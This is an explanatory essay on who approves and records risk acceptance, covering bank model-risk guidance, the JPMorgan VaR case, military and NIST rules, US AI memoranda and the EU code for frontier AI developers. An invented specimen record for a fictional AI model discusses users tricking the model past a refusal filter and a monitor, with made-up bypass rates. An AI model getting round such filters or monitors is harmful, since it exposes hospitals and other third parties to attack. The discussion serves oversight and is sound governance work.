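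Sometimes the business wants to start using a model before the validators have finished, and the Federal Reserve accepts that reasons such as an urgent business need may justify this. In that case the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The 2011 guidance let control staff grant such exceptions temporarily, subject to controls such as a timetable for completing the validation. The new text doesn't mention a timetable, which is a loss because banks soon find it hard to stop using an unvalidated model that makes money.

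Banks keep monitoring a model after approval because borrowers and markets change. The bank might review the loan model if defaults among employees pass 2.5%, and then adjust it, rebuild it or add an overlay (a manual correction to the output). Banks limit a model's use and monitor it because even good validation leaves some risk. The OCC (2011) wrote in the bulletin that accompanied the old guidance that model risk "can be diminished but not eliminated".

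### Effective challenge and the standing to refuse

If a validator finds the problem with self-employed borrowers and the lending department ignores her, her finding changes nothing. Supervisors call criticism that leads to change "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes, and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence.

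Incentives, competence and influence can each fail separately. A validator has poor incentives if her bonus depends on the product she is testing. She lacks competence if she can't follow the mathematics, which is a danger when the developers are the only people at the bank who can. Influence is the hardest to arrange. The full 2011 guidance said it comes from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and support from higher management, and that control staff should have the authority to restrict how the bank used a model.

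SR 26-2 keeps the idea in different words. The people who challenge a model need suitable expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". But the agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk management. They have a point, since a separate department can also approve models without proper scrutiny. Still, a rigorous reviewer who works for the head of lending may find it hard to tell him that his product should wait.

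Influence is also weaker than a power of concurrence. Validators have that power if the bank's policy forbids anyone to use a model until the validators approve it. If the policy only requires the business to respond to their findings, they are advisers. Either arrangement could satisfy the guidance, provided the advisers had enough standing to get things changed.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

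In 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a value-at-risk (VaR) model on the strength of repairs that nobody had yet made. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. JPMorgan used a 95% daily VaR, an estimate that the portfolio's losses should exceed on about one trading day in 20.

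In January 2012, the office's growing portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the bank's chief risk officer approved an increase to $140 million until the end of the month. Meanwhile, the office was seeking approval for a new VaR model, and the bank's model reviewers approved it on 30 January. The new model cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, according to a March 2013 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which put the office back under its limit without selling anything.

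JPMorgan's reviewers knew about some of the weaknesses in the Chief Investment Office's value-at-risk (VaR) model. The bank's management task force reported in January 2013 that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. The reviewers approved it with an action plan that included automating the process, but the office did not complete the work and nobody made it do so. The model's developer had never built a VaR model before and did not get the support he had asked for. The task force also found some evidence that pressure from the office had hurried the review and might have made the reviewers more willing to overlook operational flaws.

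One mistake was elementary. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. It divided by their sum. For a rate that rises from 100 to 104, the two calculations give:

4 ÷ 102 = 3.9%

4 ÷ 204 = 2.0%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every change and made the market look less volatile than it was. The task force thought the error had probably lowered the VaR but could not say exactly how much. Automating the spreadsheets might have exposed the error, since somebody would have had to write the formula again.

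The Senate inquiry found that the portfolio kept growing, with its notional size rising from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter. Notional size is the face value of the contracts, which is much larger than the amount at risk. In May, JPMorgan went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for that quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

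The model was only part of the cause of the loss. The Senate inquiry counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of the year. Managers mostly ignored these signals, and a correct VaR would have added one more. But under the old model, traders needed the chief executive's approval to exceed the limit. The new model halved the VaR figure, so they could take more risk without asking him. The reviewers whose approval made this possible were judging a formula. Engineers make the same mistake when they rate a Serious hazard as Medium, but here one approval lowered the rating of an entire portfolio.

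The weakness of conditional approval is that the bank can use the model before repairing it, so the people who need the model have little reason to hurry the repairs. A condition works better if permission to use the model ends automatically at the deadline. JPMorgan did put an end date on the higher VaR limit, which the chief executive had to approve.

### What the 2026 guidance leaves to each bank

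The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, although it may also be relevant to smaller banks with unusually complex or widespread models. The agencies state that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor model management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

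The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the change for national banks, also withdrew its examiner handbook on the subject. The agencies wanted banks to match their effort to each model's risk. There is a good case for this, because a bank that spends months validating a trivial model has less time for one that could ruin the bank.

The 2026 text, however, says almost nothing about who approves a model. It mentions a model being "approved for use" in a passage about monitoring, and notes that good documentation helps a bank track exceptions. It says banks should make clear which individuals are responsible for development, validation and monitoring, and watch for conflicts of interest between them. It doesn't name an approver, set a minimum rank or require a more senior signature for riskier models. A bank could let a junior manager approve its most important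 model and still be following the text, although an examiner might well call that unsound.

### Generative AI falls outside it

The guidance covers traditional statistical models and simpler forms of AI. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank's general risk management is supposed to deal with them.

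*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, accepts that the old guidance, SR 11-7, suited language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it for these systems without replacing it. It argues that SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and an independent validator. When several AI agents work in a chain, each uses the previous one's output, so it's harder to tell whose mistake caused the damage. The piece asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes "without making a phone call first".

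In April, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, and reported that examiners had begun asking banks about their AI controls, including "kill switches". The agencies do not appear to have published the request by early December 2026. The FDIC has issued a request that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns examinations of banks' computer systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

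On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework telling its examiners what to look for in "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers, from Tier 4, where people control the system and no customer or financial data are exposed, to Tier 1, where the system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. A simple program that can move money may therefore need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts memos. The military similarly considers how much a piece of software controls and how bad a mishap could be.

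The tiers do not determine who signs. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC assigns no fixed controls to them and creates no new requirements. The framework is more demanding about the person who reviews an AI system's actions. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that this reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or halt those actions, and that clicking to approve whatever appears is not meaningful oversight. This applies effective challenge to the system's daily actions as well as to the decision to adopt it.

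Banks often buy AI from other companies, and the agencies do discuss risk acceptance directly in that context. In September 2026, they proposed new guidance on suppliers and other third parties, with "residual risk acceptance" as one of its four components, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026). A bank could accept a remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or where the bank has few alternatives. The risk should fall within the bank's established appetite and tolerances, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Banking Agencies Propose Overhaul of Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). These could serve as an acceptance limit if the bank's board set a firm figure, but the choice of figure is left to the bank. This guidance would not be enforceable either, and the agencies have extended the comment period to 16 December.

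### Britain and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects each firm to give responsibility for its whole model risk framework to the most appropriate holder of a Senior Management Function, a role that nobody may fill without the regulators' approval. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, sets out this expectation and took effect in May 2024 for firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, so a model that understates risk also reduces the bank's protection against them.

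This senior manager is accountable for the system but does not have to sign for every model. If the bank approves a weak model, the regulator can ask her why the process allowed it. This gives her a reason to care who approves what, but the British statement leaves her bank to decide how senior each approver must be.

Canada comes closest to the military's idea. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI asks banks, insurers and other federally regulated institutions to give each model a risk rating and to match the intensity of oversight, including approval, to that rating. Riskier models should therefore face more demanding approval, but each institution decides how senior the approver must be for each rating. OSFI's definition of a model includes AI, without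 the American exception for generative and agentic systems.

| | United States (SR 26-2) | United Kingdom (SS1/23) | Canada (E-23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
| Mainly for | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Firms that use their own models to set capital | All federally regulated financial institutions |
| Senior person answerable | None named | A senior manager in a role that needs regulators' approval | Left to the institution |
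| Does approval follow the model's risk? | Oversight should match materiality, but no approver is specified | The firm sets the ranks | Yes, but the institution sets the ranks |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Not excluded | Included |

### Set beside the military's rules

A bank's validators test the model themselves, with their own data if they can get it. The military standard leaves this work largely to the programme's own engineers and contractor. An independent engineer checking the armoured vehicle might have noticed that its valve and latch could fail from the same corrosion.

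Banks also make more use of limited approval than the military does. The military accepts a risk for a specified configuration and event, which limits the acceptance to some extent, but a bank can cap its exposure in dollars and raise the cap as evidence comes in. This is easier for a bank because it can lend to 300 self-employed people and see how many default, whereas nobody would approve exposing 300 soldiers to a dangerous ramp to measure the death rate.

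Banks have no public table that matches the size of the risk to the rank of the signatory. Many have one in their internal policies, which examiners can ask to see but depositors and journalists can't. Two banks with identical models may send them to very different people for approval. The US military publishes its three tiers of signatory, so anyone who can find out who signed can check whether the right official accepted a High risk.

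A public table is less necessary when the people who approve a risk also pay for it. JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion but stayed in business, and its shareholders bore most of the loss. If a bank fails because its models were wrong, the deposit insurance fund may have to cover losses and borrowers may be unable to get loans, though neither had any say in the approval.

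## What an acceptance record should contain and when it lapses

To find out whether a failed bank approved its models properly, a borrower has to rely on what the bank wrote down. She would learn little from a signature without also knowing which model the signatory had in mind, how large he believed the risk was, and whether anyone had objected.

Four American documents supply most of the fields that an acceptance record needs, though no single standard lists them all. The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E requires a hazard tracking system with at least eight kinds of data, and its optional Task 106 extends the list to 19 when the government writes it into a contract. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force organisation that runs test facilities, has its own format in *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026). Civilian agencies use *Risk Management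 Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a guide from the national standards institute, NIST, to decide whether to run a computer system. The fourth is the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House memorandum also known as M-25-21.

### The system, the hazard and the people exposed

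The record should begin with the exact version of the system and the use that the signatory is approving. Task 106 requires the hardware design or software release to which each hazard applies, and the system's mode, such as maintenance, transport or operation. If the record omits the version, a company can test one version and release another under the same name. The use matters as much as the version, because a model that only answers questions may become far more dangerous when a customer lets it run commands on a network, even if the model itself is unchanged.

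The record should also describe the hazard and the people exposed to it. Task 106 has separate entries for the hazard, its cause, its effects and the resulting mishap. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex also separates harm to people, equipment and the environment from lost working time, because a measure that protects one may do nothing for another. For example, an evacuation alarm protects the staff of a wind tunnel but not the tunnel. The complex bans vague words such as "unsafe" from the description. If a record describes the hazard only as "cyber misuse", nobody can tell later whether the signatory was thinking of defaced websites or of hospitals without power.

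### The size of the risk and the evidence for it

The record needs to state the risk before and after safeguards, as MIL-STD-882E requires. Two risks may both be rated Medium under that standard when an official signs, although one started as High and the other was always Medium. An official who sees only the final rating cannot tell that the first depends heavily on its safeguards.

The record should also state the unit of exposure for each probability. The complex puts the chance of human error in safety-critical work at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. It does not let analysts rate a mishap's probability below level C if a major safeguard relies on somebody doing the right thing, however well trained the staff are.

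The evidence field should show how uncertain the estimate is. If one filter blocks all of 100 test attacks and another blocks all of 10,000, both score 100%, but with 95% confidence the first could still let through up to 3% of similar attacks and the second up to 0.03%. The field should therefore give the number of tests beside the score, along with the assumptions, which the complex requires analysts to state clearly and justify.

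Evidence of a problem can also disappear when somebody fixes it. To prevent this, NIST has assessors add retest results to their report without changing the original findings. An official can then see that a control failed before it passed, and may ask how long the repair will hold.

### Safeguards and rejected alternatives

For each safeguard, the record should state which hazard it reduces and how someone showed, as MIL-STD-882E requires, that it is in place and works. The complex requires safeguards to be in place before work starts. JPMorgan's reviewers had no such rule when they approved a model on the basis of repairs that were never made.

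This field also protects the safeguard. An engineer might switch off a slow filter to save computing costs, without knowing that the chief executive accepted a risk on the assumption that the filter would stay on. If the record links the filter to the acceptance, someone has a chance to stop the engineer.

The record should include rejected alternatives, which are easy to leave out because the organisation has decided not to pursue them. MIL-STD-882E requires engineers to record the options they identified and the reduction in risk they expected from each. At the test complex, if the risk is still High or Medium on the local scale, analysts may recommend further measures with a cost estimate. If they know of none that would help, they must say so. The signatory can then see how far more money or time would reduce the risk. Without this field, someone investigating a death under the armoured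 vehicle's ramp could not tell whether the Army had considered a second lock and refused to pay for it or had never thought of one.

### Dissent and the reason for accepting

Task 106 has no field for dissent. The closest rule is in M-25-21, which requires an independent reviewer's comments to be included in the assessment of an AI system and to reach the person accepting the risk. A good record would go further and include any serious objection in the objector's own words, followed by the signatory's answer. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know that engineers had advised against it, which they could not have said if the advice had been on the page they signed.

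An employee may keep quiet if the acceptance record will show her name beside an objection that annoyed her boss, and a company's lawyers may worry about how a recorded objection would look in court. An organisation can let the objector withhold her name, but it cannot remove the legal risk without also losing its proof that it considered the objection.

The record should also give the reason for accepting the risk, which Task 106 does not require either. NIST expects the reasons for accepting particular weaknesses to inform an agency's repair plan, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires a written justification. A commander might accept an unreliable radio, for example, because her troops leave on Monday and no other radio is available. That reason no longer holds once a better radio arrives, but if she did not record it, her successor may assume that the old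 radio was good enough.

### Conditions and signatures

A condition needs a named person, a deadline and a stated consequence if nobody meets it. Task 106 covers the named person by requiring an "action person" for each hazard.

Under Task 106, the entry for the acceptance gives the signatory's title and organisation, the date and the location of the signed document. It gives the same details for any user representative who has to concur. The title helps because people change jobs, but the signed document should also name the signatory and state the rule that entitles that person to accept the risk. The date shows whether the acceptance was signed before anyone was exposed to the risk.

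Concurrences need the same detail, including what each person agreed to. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex allows the chair of a safety review board to sign for all its members once they have agreed to the final plan. This saves time, but the signature page cannot show that a member agreed reluctantly or only to the part she understood.

A record with all these fields could become so long that nobody reads it. The complex deals with this by requiring an analysis that a reviewer with little or no knowledge of the system can understand. The signatory needs a few clear pages, with the test reports attached.

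### How US civilian agencies authorise a computer system

NIST puts many of these fields into a package that goes to an authorising official, the senior manager who accepts the risk of running a system. Suppose an agency wants to open a website for disability claims. The system owner, who is responsible for the site, sends the official four things:

- an executive summary of the main risks;
- security and privacy plans, which describe the controls that the agency has put in place or intends to;
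- assessment reports on whether those controls work;
- a plan of action and milestones for correcting known weaknesses.

The official can ask for additional documents, such as a contingency plan. Suppose the assessor finds that the website does not lock an account after repeated wrong passwords. The official can either have the owner fix this first or accept the weakness. If she accepts it, the finding stays in the assessment report and staff watch for changes in the risk.

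The authorizing official may let a representative analyse the risk and choose how to respond, but not accept it. Under NIST's rule, acceptance "cannot be delegated to other officials within the organization", so a busy executive cannot pass the signature to a deputy who would find it harder to refuse. Unlike the military's rule, NIST's does not require a higher-ranking official to accept a larger risk. The authorizing official must consult the agency's senior official for risk management before deciding, but does not need that person's agreement.

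She can make one of four decisions:

- **Authorisation to operate:** the system may run for a set period under set conditions.
- **Common control authorisation:** several systems may rely on a shared safeguard, such as a login service.
- **Authorisation to use:** an agency relies on another organisation's package for a system that a federal body has already authorised, as the NIST text reproduced by Rise8 explains.
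- **Denial:** the system may not run, or the agency may not use the shared safeguard.

Common controls save work, but they also connect acceptances that look separate. The claims website inherits the risk of the login service, which a different official accepts. If the service turns out to be weak, every system that uses it carries more risk than its responsible official accepted.

An authorisation to operate can be very narrow. If the agency needs to test the website before all its controls are ready, the official can authorise it for the length of the test, admit only a few users, increase monitoring and switch off every function the test does not need. Her decision document states these conditions and the date the authorisation ends, and the system owner has to acknowledge the conditions and carry them out.

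It is a weakness that the system owner prepares the package, because she wants the website to open and the busy official may read little beyond her summary. The official can reduce this danger by reading the assessor's findings and questioning him directly.

### The signature that M-25-21 requires

The Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying "high-impact" AI. The assessment must include risk acceptance, "supported by a signature from the individual accepting the risk" (section 4(b)(ii)(G)). AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as who receives a disability benefit.

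The assessment must also cover the AI's purpose, expected benefit, data quality, costs and possible effects on the public, and include a schedule for reassessment and the results of an independent review. The reviewer works for the agency but must have had no part in developing the system. The signature does not replace the authorisation of the underlying computer system, so a claims website that uses AI to judge applications may need two acceptances.

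The memorandum covers agencies' use of AI and does not apply to a company that releases a model to the public. National security systems and the intelligence agencies are also exempt from the signature requirement. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

M-25-21 takes the opposite approach to seniority from the military's rules. It requires agencies to let trained, accountable officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose whoever is accountable for the result of the AI's work. Like the risk owners in ISO/IEC 27001, that person knows the system well but may be judging their own work.

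The rules for waivers are much stricter. Only the chief AI officer can excuse a system from a requirement such as testing before deployment, and he cannot delegate that decision. He must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary where the law allows. But if the agency runs the test, finds a serious risk and accepts it, a junior official's signature may be enough, and the memorandum does not require a public summary.

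### What reopens an acceptance

The signatory accepts the risk of one configuration in one use, with its safeguards working. If a safeguard fails, the risk is greater than the one she accepted. If the Army discovered that the valves on its armoured vehicles did not hold, the risk from the ramp would be High again under MIL-STD-882E, and the program executive officer's signature would no longer be enough.

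New evidence can have the same effect, whether it reveals a new hazard or shows that a known risk is higher than previously estimated. Section 4.3.7 of the standard also requires acceptance of the revised risk when experience shows that it is lower. A lower rating can move the decision to a less senior official, so the evidence for it is worth checking.

Changes to a system are harder to judge, because most are harmless. The test complex has the strictest rule, requiring a revised analysis and a new approval after any change to the subject of the analysis. M-25-21 requires agencies to plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", one that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. For a continuously monitored system, NIST generally calls for a new authorisation when an event raises the risk above the level the official accepted.

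The strict rule would be unworkable for software that changes every day. The looser ones depend on who decides whether a change is significant, and the team that made the change has a reason to say it is not. FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, has a reasonable compromise. Under its guidance on ATO Pathways, the provider describes in advance the types of change that would affect the risk, and the authorising official approves that list, so they debate what counts as significant before anyone is waiting to ship an update.

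Somebody also has to notice the change. The Department of Defense suggests including risk staff in configuration control, the process by which engineers approve changes to a system.

### Why an acceptance also needs an end date

Risk can grow even if nobody changes the system. Suppose 1 in 200 attempts to trick an AI model succeeds on the day of release, and attackers' success rate doubles every two months as they share methods. After six months, 1 in 25 attempts succeeds. The change on any single day would be too small for anyone to notice, but if the acceptance had an end date, the company would have to test the model again.

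MIL-STD-882E's rules on risk acceptance set no end date. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex does set one, and acceptances for riskier systems expire sooner. The Complex uses its own risk scale, so its levels do not match those in MIL-STD-882E.

| Level at the complex | Level in MIL-STD-882E | Who accepts the risk | Approval expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Commander of the complex | 1 year |
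| Medium | Serious | Group or division commander or director | 2 years |
| Low | Medium or Low | Squadron commander or director | 3 years |

If the analysis is overdue, the approval is no longer valid. A mishap in one of the Air Force's three most serious classes triggers an early review, and work cannot resume until the right person has approved the revised analysis. Staff at the complex also may not submit an analysis for review if it leaves a High risk to people, which is close to an acceptance limit.

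A manager can ask to continue past the end date under the overdue analysis if a technical authority and the safety office agree and the official who accepts the risk approves. This is sensible when a test is nearly finished and the reviewer is ill, but the end date would mean little if such extensions became routine.

NIST lets the authorising official choose when an authorisation ends and change that date at any time if she becomes more concerned. An agency can also omit the end date under "ongoing authorisation", provided it monitors the system well enough for the official to keep reviewing the risk. This has a real advantage, because continuous test results might reveal a problem within hours, while an annual review can become little more than updating the date on last year's documents. But without an end date, the system keeps running even if the official stops reading the results. With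 one, it eventually stops unless she renews the authorisation.

Stopping a system can also do harm. If claimants depend on the disability website, switching it off at midnight could leave some of them without money. M-25-21 requires agencies to discontinue non-compliant AI "safely", and an acceptance record should include a plan for doing so, such as returning to paper forms or disabling only the riskiest function. Without a plan, the official may renew an acceptance she no longer believes in, because she has no safe way to end it.

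### A specimen record for an AI model

Everything in the record below is invented, including the company, model, people and figures. The record covers one hazard, and a real release would need several such records and an estimate of the combined risk from all the hazards.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and use | Heron 5, build 5.0.3, with refusal filter 12 and account monitor 7. Public chat and programming interface. |
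| Hazard | A user tricks the model into writing code that shuts down a hospital's network. Patients could die. |
| People exposed | Hospital patients and staff in every country, most of whom have no dealings with the company. |
| Risk before safeguards | 2 expected attacks in six months. |
| Risk after safeguards | 0.001 expected attacks in six months, or about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack. About 1 in 25 if every estimate is at its pessimistic end. |
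| Evidence and uncertainty | **Attempts:** 400 in six months (range 100 to 1,000), from the previous model's logs. **Filter:** 12 of 2,400 test attempts got past it, or 0.5% (0.3% to 0.9%). **Monitor:** it missed 5 of 50 attempts that had already beaten the filter, or 10% (3% to 22%). **Attacks:** 1 in 200 users who get help would cause a shutdown (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50), in the judgement of six outside specialists. |
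| Safeguards relied on | The filter and the monitor. Security staff confirmed on 24 February 2027 that both were running on every account. |
| Alternatives rejected | **Release to vetted organisations only:** would cut attempts to about 20 and the risk to 1 in 20,000. Rejected because small hospitals use the model to find flaws in their own systems and would lose access. **Three-month delay to build a second monitor:** would halve the number of missed attempts. Rejected for the same reason. |
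| Dissent | Anna Whitlock, lead tester: "Fifty attempts are too few, and all of them were in English. We should wait for 300 more." Answer: the sample is small, so the tests are now condition 1. |
| Reason for accepting | In a trial, 140 small hospitals used the model to find and repair 610 flaws. The signatory judges that this benefit outweighs the remaining risk. |
| Conditions | **1.** Anna Whitlock completes 300 more attempts in five languages by 31 March. If she is late or the monitor misses more than 45, the head of security disables the model's advanced cyber functions that day. **2.** The head of security brings a second monitor into use by 1 June, or this acceptance ends. |
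| Expiry and triggers | 31 August 2027. Earlier if anyone changes the model, a safeguard or the permitted use; if more than 1% of weekly test attempts beat the filter; if either safeguard fails for over an hour; if logs show more than 1,000 attempts; or if the company learns of an attack that the model assisted. The head of security then disables the advanced cyber functions without further approval. |
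| Concurrence | David Lindqvist, head of safety assurance, who reports to the board. He agrees that the evidence is sound, that the signatory may accept this risk and that the risk is acceptable. 26 February 2027. Nobody represents the hospitals. |
| Signatory | Margaret Hollis, chief executive, under section 3 of the company's risk policy, which reserves risks of death to her. Signed 27 February 2027, for release on 1 March. |

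A reader can check the estimates from the evidence field:

Before safeguards: 400 × 1/200 = 2

After safeguards: 400 × 0.005 × 0.10 × 1/200 = 0.001

Pessimistic: 1,000 × 0.009 × 0.22 × 1/50 ≈ 0.04, or 1 in 25

The testers tried the monitor only on attempts that had already got past the filter, so the calculation does not assume that the two safeguards fail independently. That assumption was the weak point in the case for the ramp's valve and latch.

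The four estimates are unlikely to all be at their pessimistic end at once, but the gap between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 25 is still uncomfortable. The largest part of the gap comes from the specialists' judgement, which could be too optimistic by a factor of four. Anna Whitlock's extra tests will improve the estimate for the monitor but not the specialists' estimate.

The company could perhaps have vetted small hospitals quickly and kept most of the benefit at a twentieth of the risk, so its decision is open to challenge. An outsider can make that argument only because the record includes the rejected option and its estimated effect.

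### The same record done badly

This version describes the same release, except that the monitor is not yet running.

| Field | Defective entry | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System and use | Heron 5 and later versions | Covers models that nobody has tested, for any use. |
| Hazard and people exposed | Cyber misuse | Names neither the harm nor the victims. |
| Risk | Low | Gives no scale, no period and no rating before safeguards. |
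| Evidence | The model refuses 99.5% of harmful requests | Omits the number of tests. In 400 attempts, two would still succeed. |
| Safeguards | Refusal filter; account monitor (full rollout in May) | Counts a safeguard that is not in place. |
| Alternatives | None practicable | Hides the option of a vetted release. |
| Dissent | Safety team consulted | Does not say what the team advised. |
| Reason | The risk is acceptable | Repeats the decision instead of explaining it. |
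| Conditions | Continue to improve monitoring | Has no deadline, no responsible person and no consequence. |
| Expiry | Reviewed periodically | Lets the acceptance continue if nobody reviews it. |
| Concurrence and signatory | Launch Committee, 3 March 2027 | Names no person and no source of authority, and comes two days after release. |

The entry for safeguards does the most damage. Until May, only the filter stands between an attacker and the model's help, so the expected number of attacks over six months at that level of protection is:

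400 × 0.005 × 1/200 = 0.01, or about 1 in 100

That is ten times the risk in the first record, but the word "Low" could describe either.

Several of the defective entries are true, including that the model refuses 99.5% of the test requests and that somebody consulted the safety team. Checking only for false statements would miss most of the faults, so a reviewer needs to compare the record with the list of fields and ask for whatever is missing. The company could supply most of the missing information within days, but it could not correct the approval date, because the model had already been public for two days when the committee approved it.

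## What the law requires of frontier developers' acceptance decisions

The chief executive signed for Heron 5 because her company's own policy allowed only her to accept risks of death. Another company's policy could let a product manager sign. Whether that would be legal depends on the rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For each set of rules, the main questions are whether the developer must explicitly decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, whether it must record why, and whether someone of a stated rank must make the decision.

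The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms that arise from what those models can do. The Act leaves the method open, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one. The code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the provisions relevant to acceptance decisions.

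### A decision before every release

Under Commitment 4 of the Code, a company must decide whether the systemic risks from its model are acceptable, and it may proceed with developing, using or selling the model only if they are. At a minimum, the company must complete a full assessment before it places the model on the market.

First, the company needs criteria for accepting risk. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the harmful manipulation of people. For each risk it must define "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger, separate from authority tiers. Each tier must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, but the company can add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk itself. At least one tier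 must be above the level the model has reached.

A tier based on capabilities alone is a capability threshold, so it describes the model before safeguards are applied. The Code also requires the company to describe the safeguards needed at each tier, explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the method. The company must make that judgement for each risk and for the overall risk, whereas MIL-STD-882E has no such rule for overall risk.

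The judgement must include a safety margin. Suppose a company's tier for biological weapons starts at 60% on a set of expert planning tasks, and its new model scores 52%. Better prompts and tools raised earlier models' scores by up to 10 points after release. With a 10-point margin, the company has to treat the new model as scoring 62%, which puts it in the tier. With a 5-point margin, the score is 57% and the model stays below the tier.

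The smaller margin would be hard to defend under the Code, because the company must allow for later gains in capability, capabilities that the tests missed, and people getting around the safeguards. But the Code sets no figure and requires only that the margin be "appropriate".

If the risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must act before it proceeds. It may have to add safeguards, restrict access, or withdraw a model already on sale, and then it must repeat the assessment. Neither ISO 31000 nor MIL-STD-882E requires a company to stop in this way. The Code comes close to setting a limit on acceptable risk, but each company sets its own.

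### The written reasons

The company must explain its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

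Much of the specimen record for Heron 5 would fit into such a report. The Code requires estimates of the risk, the assumptions behind them, the test results and the safeguards' limitations. It doesn't require the company to record dissent, the options it rejected, or the name or title of whoever made the decision. A company could arguably describe "how" it decided by writing that its leadership reviewed the evidence and agreed to release the model.

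A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it promptly sends an interim version that includes its reasons for proceeding. This prevents the company from releasing a model first and working out its justification afterwards.

The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a development such as a serious incident, a near miss or a new use of the model has materially undermined its justification. If the company changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months.

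The six-month rule does not apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same. This exception leaves a gap, because attackers can get better at tricking an unchanged model. The general duty to update would still apply once the company had reason to think its safeguards were failing, but that depends on someone noticing signs of failure.

The public may see very little of this. Companies must publish summaries of their reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can obtain more, because companies must keep track of the key decisions in their risk management and give it that information on request, although they may wait for the request before compiling it. The AI Office could therefore find out who approved a release even if the model's users could not.

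### Four responsibilities, but no signatory

Commitment 8 comes closest to setting the rank of the person who accepts the risk. It requires a company to allocate four responsibilities across its board, its executives and its operational teams, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code also describes an arrangement that is presumed to meet this requirement.

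| Responsibility | What it covers | Who holds it in the presumed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the business that creates the risks, such as the head of research or of product |
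| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk management and checking it, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run that business, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Advising the board on whether the arrangements are adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

Small companies can use simpler versions, such as giving oversight to a single board member.

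None of the four responsibilities includes accepting a risk. The risk owner is the obvious person to do so, but in the presumed arrangement she also runs the business seeking the launch. Her position is much like that of the American program manager, who answers for cost and schedule. The chief risk officer is more independent and resembles NASA's technical authority, except that the Code gives him no power to withhold concurrence. The board committee supervises the process but doesn't have to approve any particular release.

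Owners can delegate parts of their responsibility to operational managers. The Code suggests dividing it by research area or product, so a manager's share depends on which part of the business she runs rather than on how many people the risk could kill.

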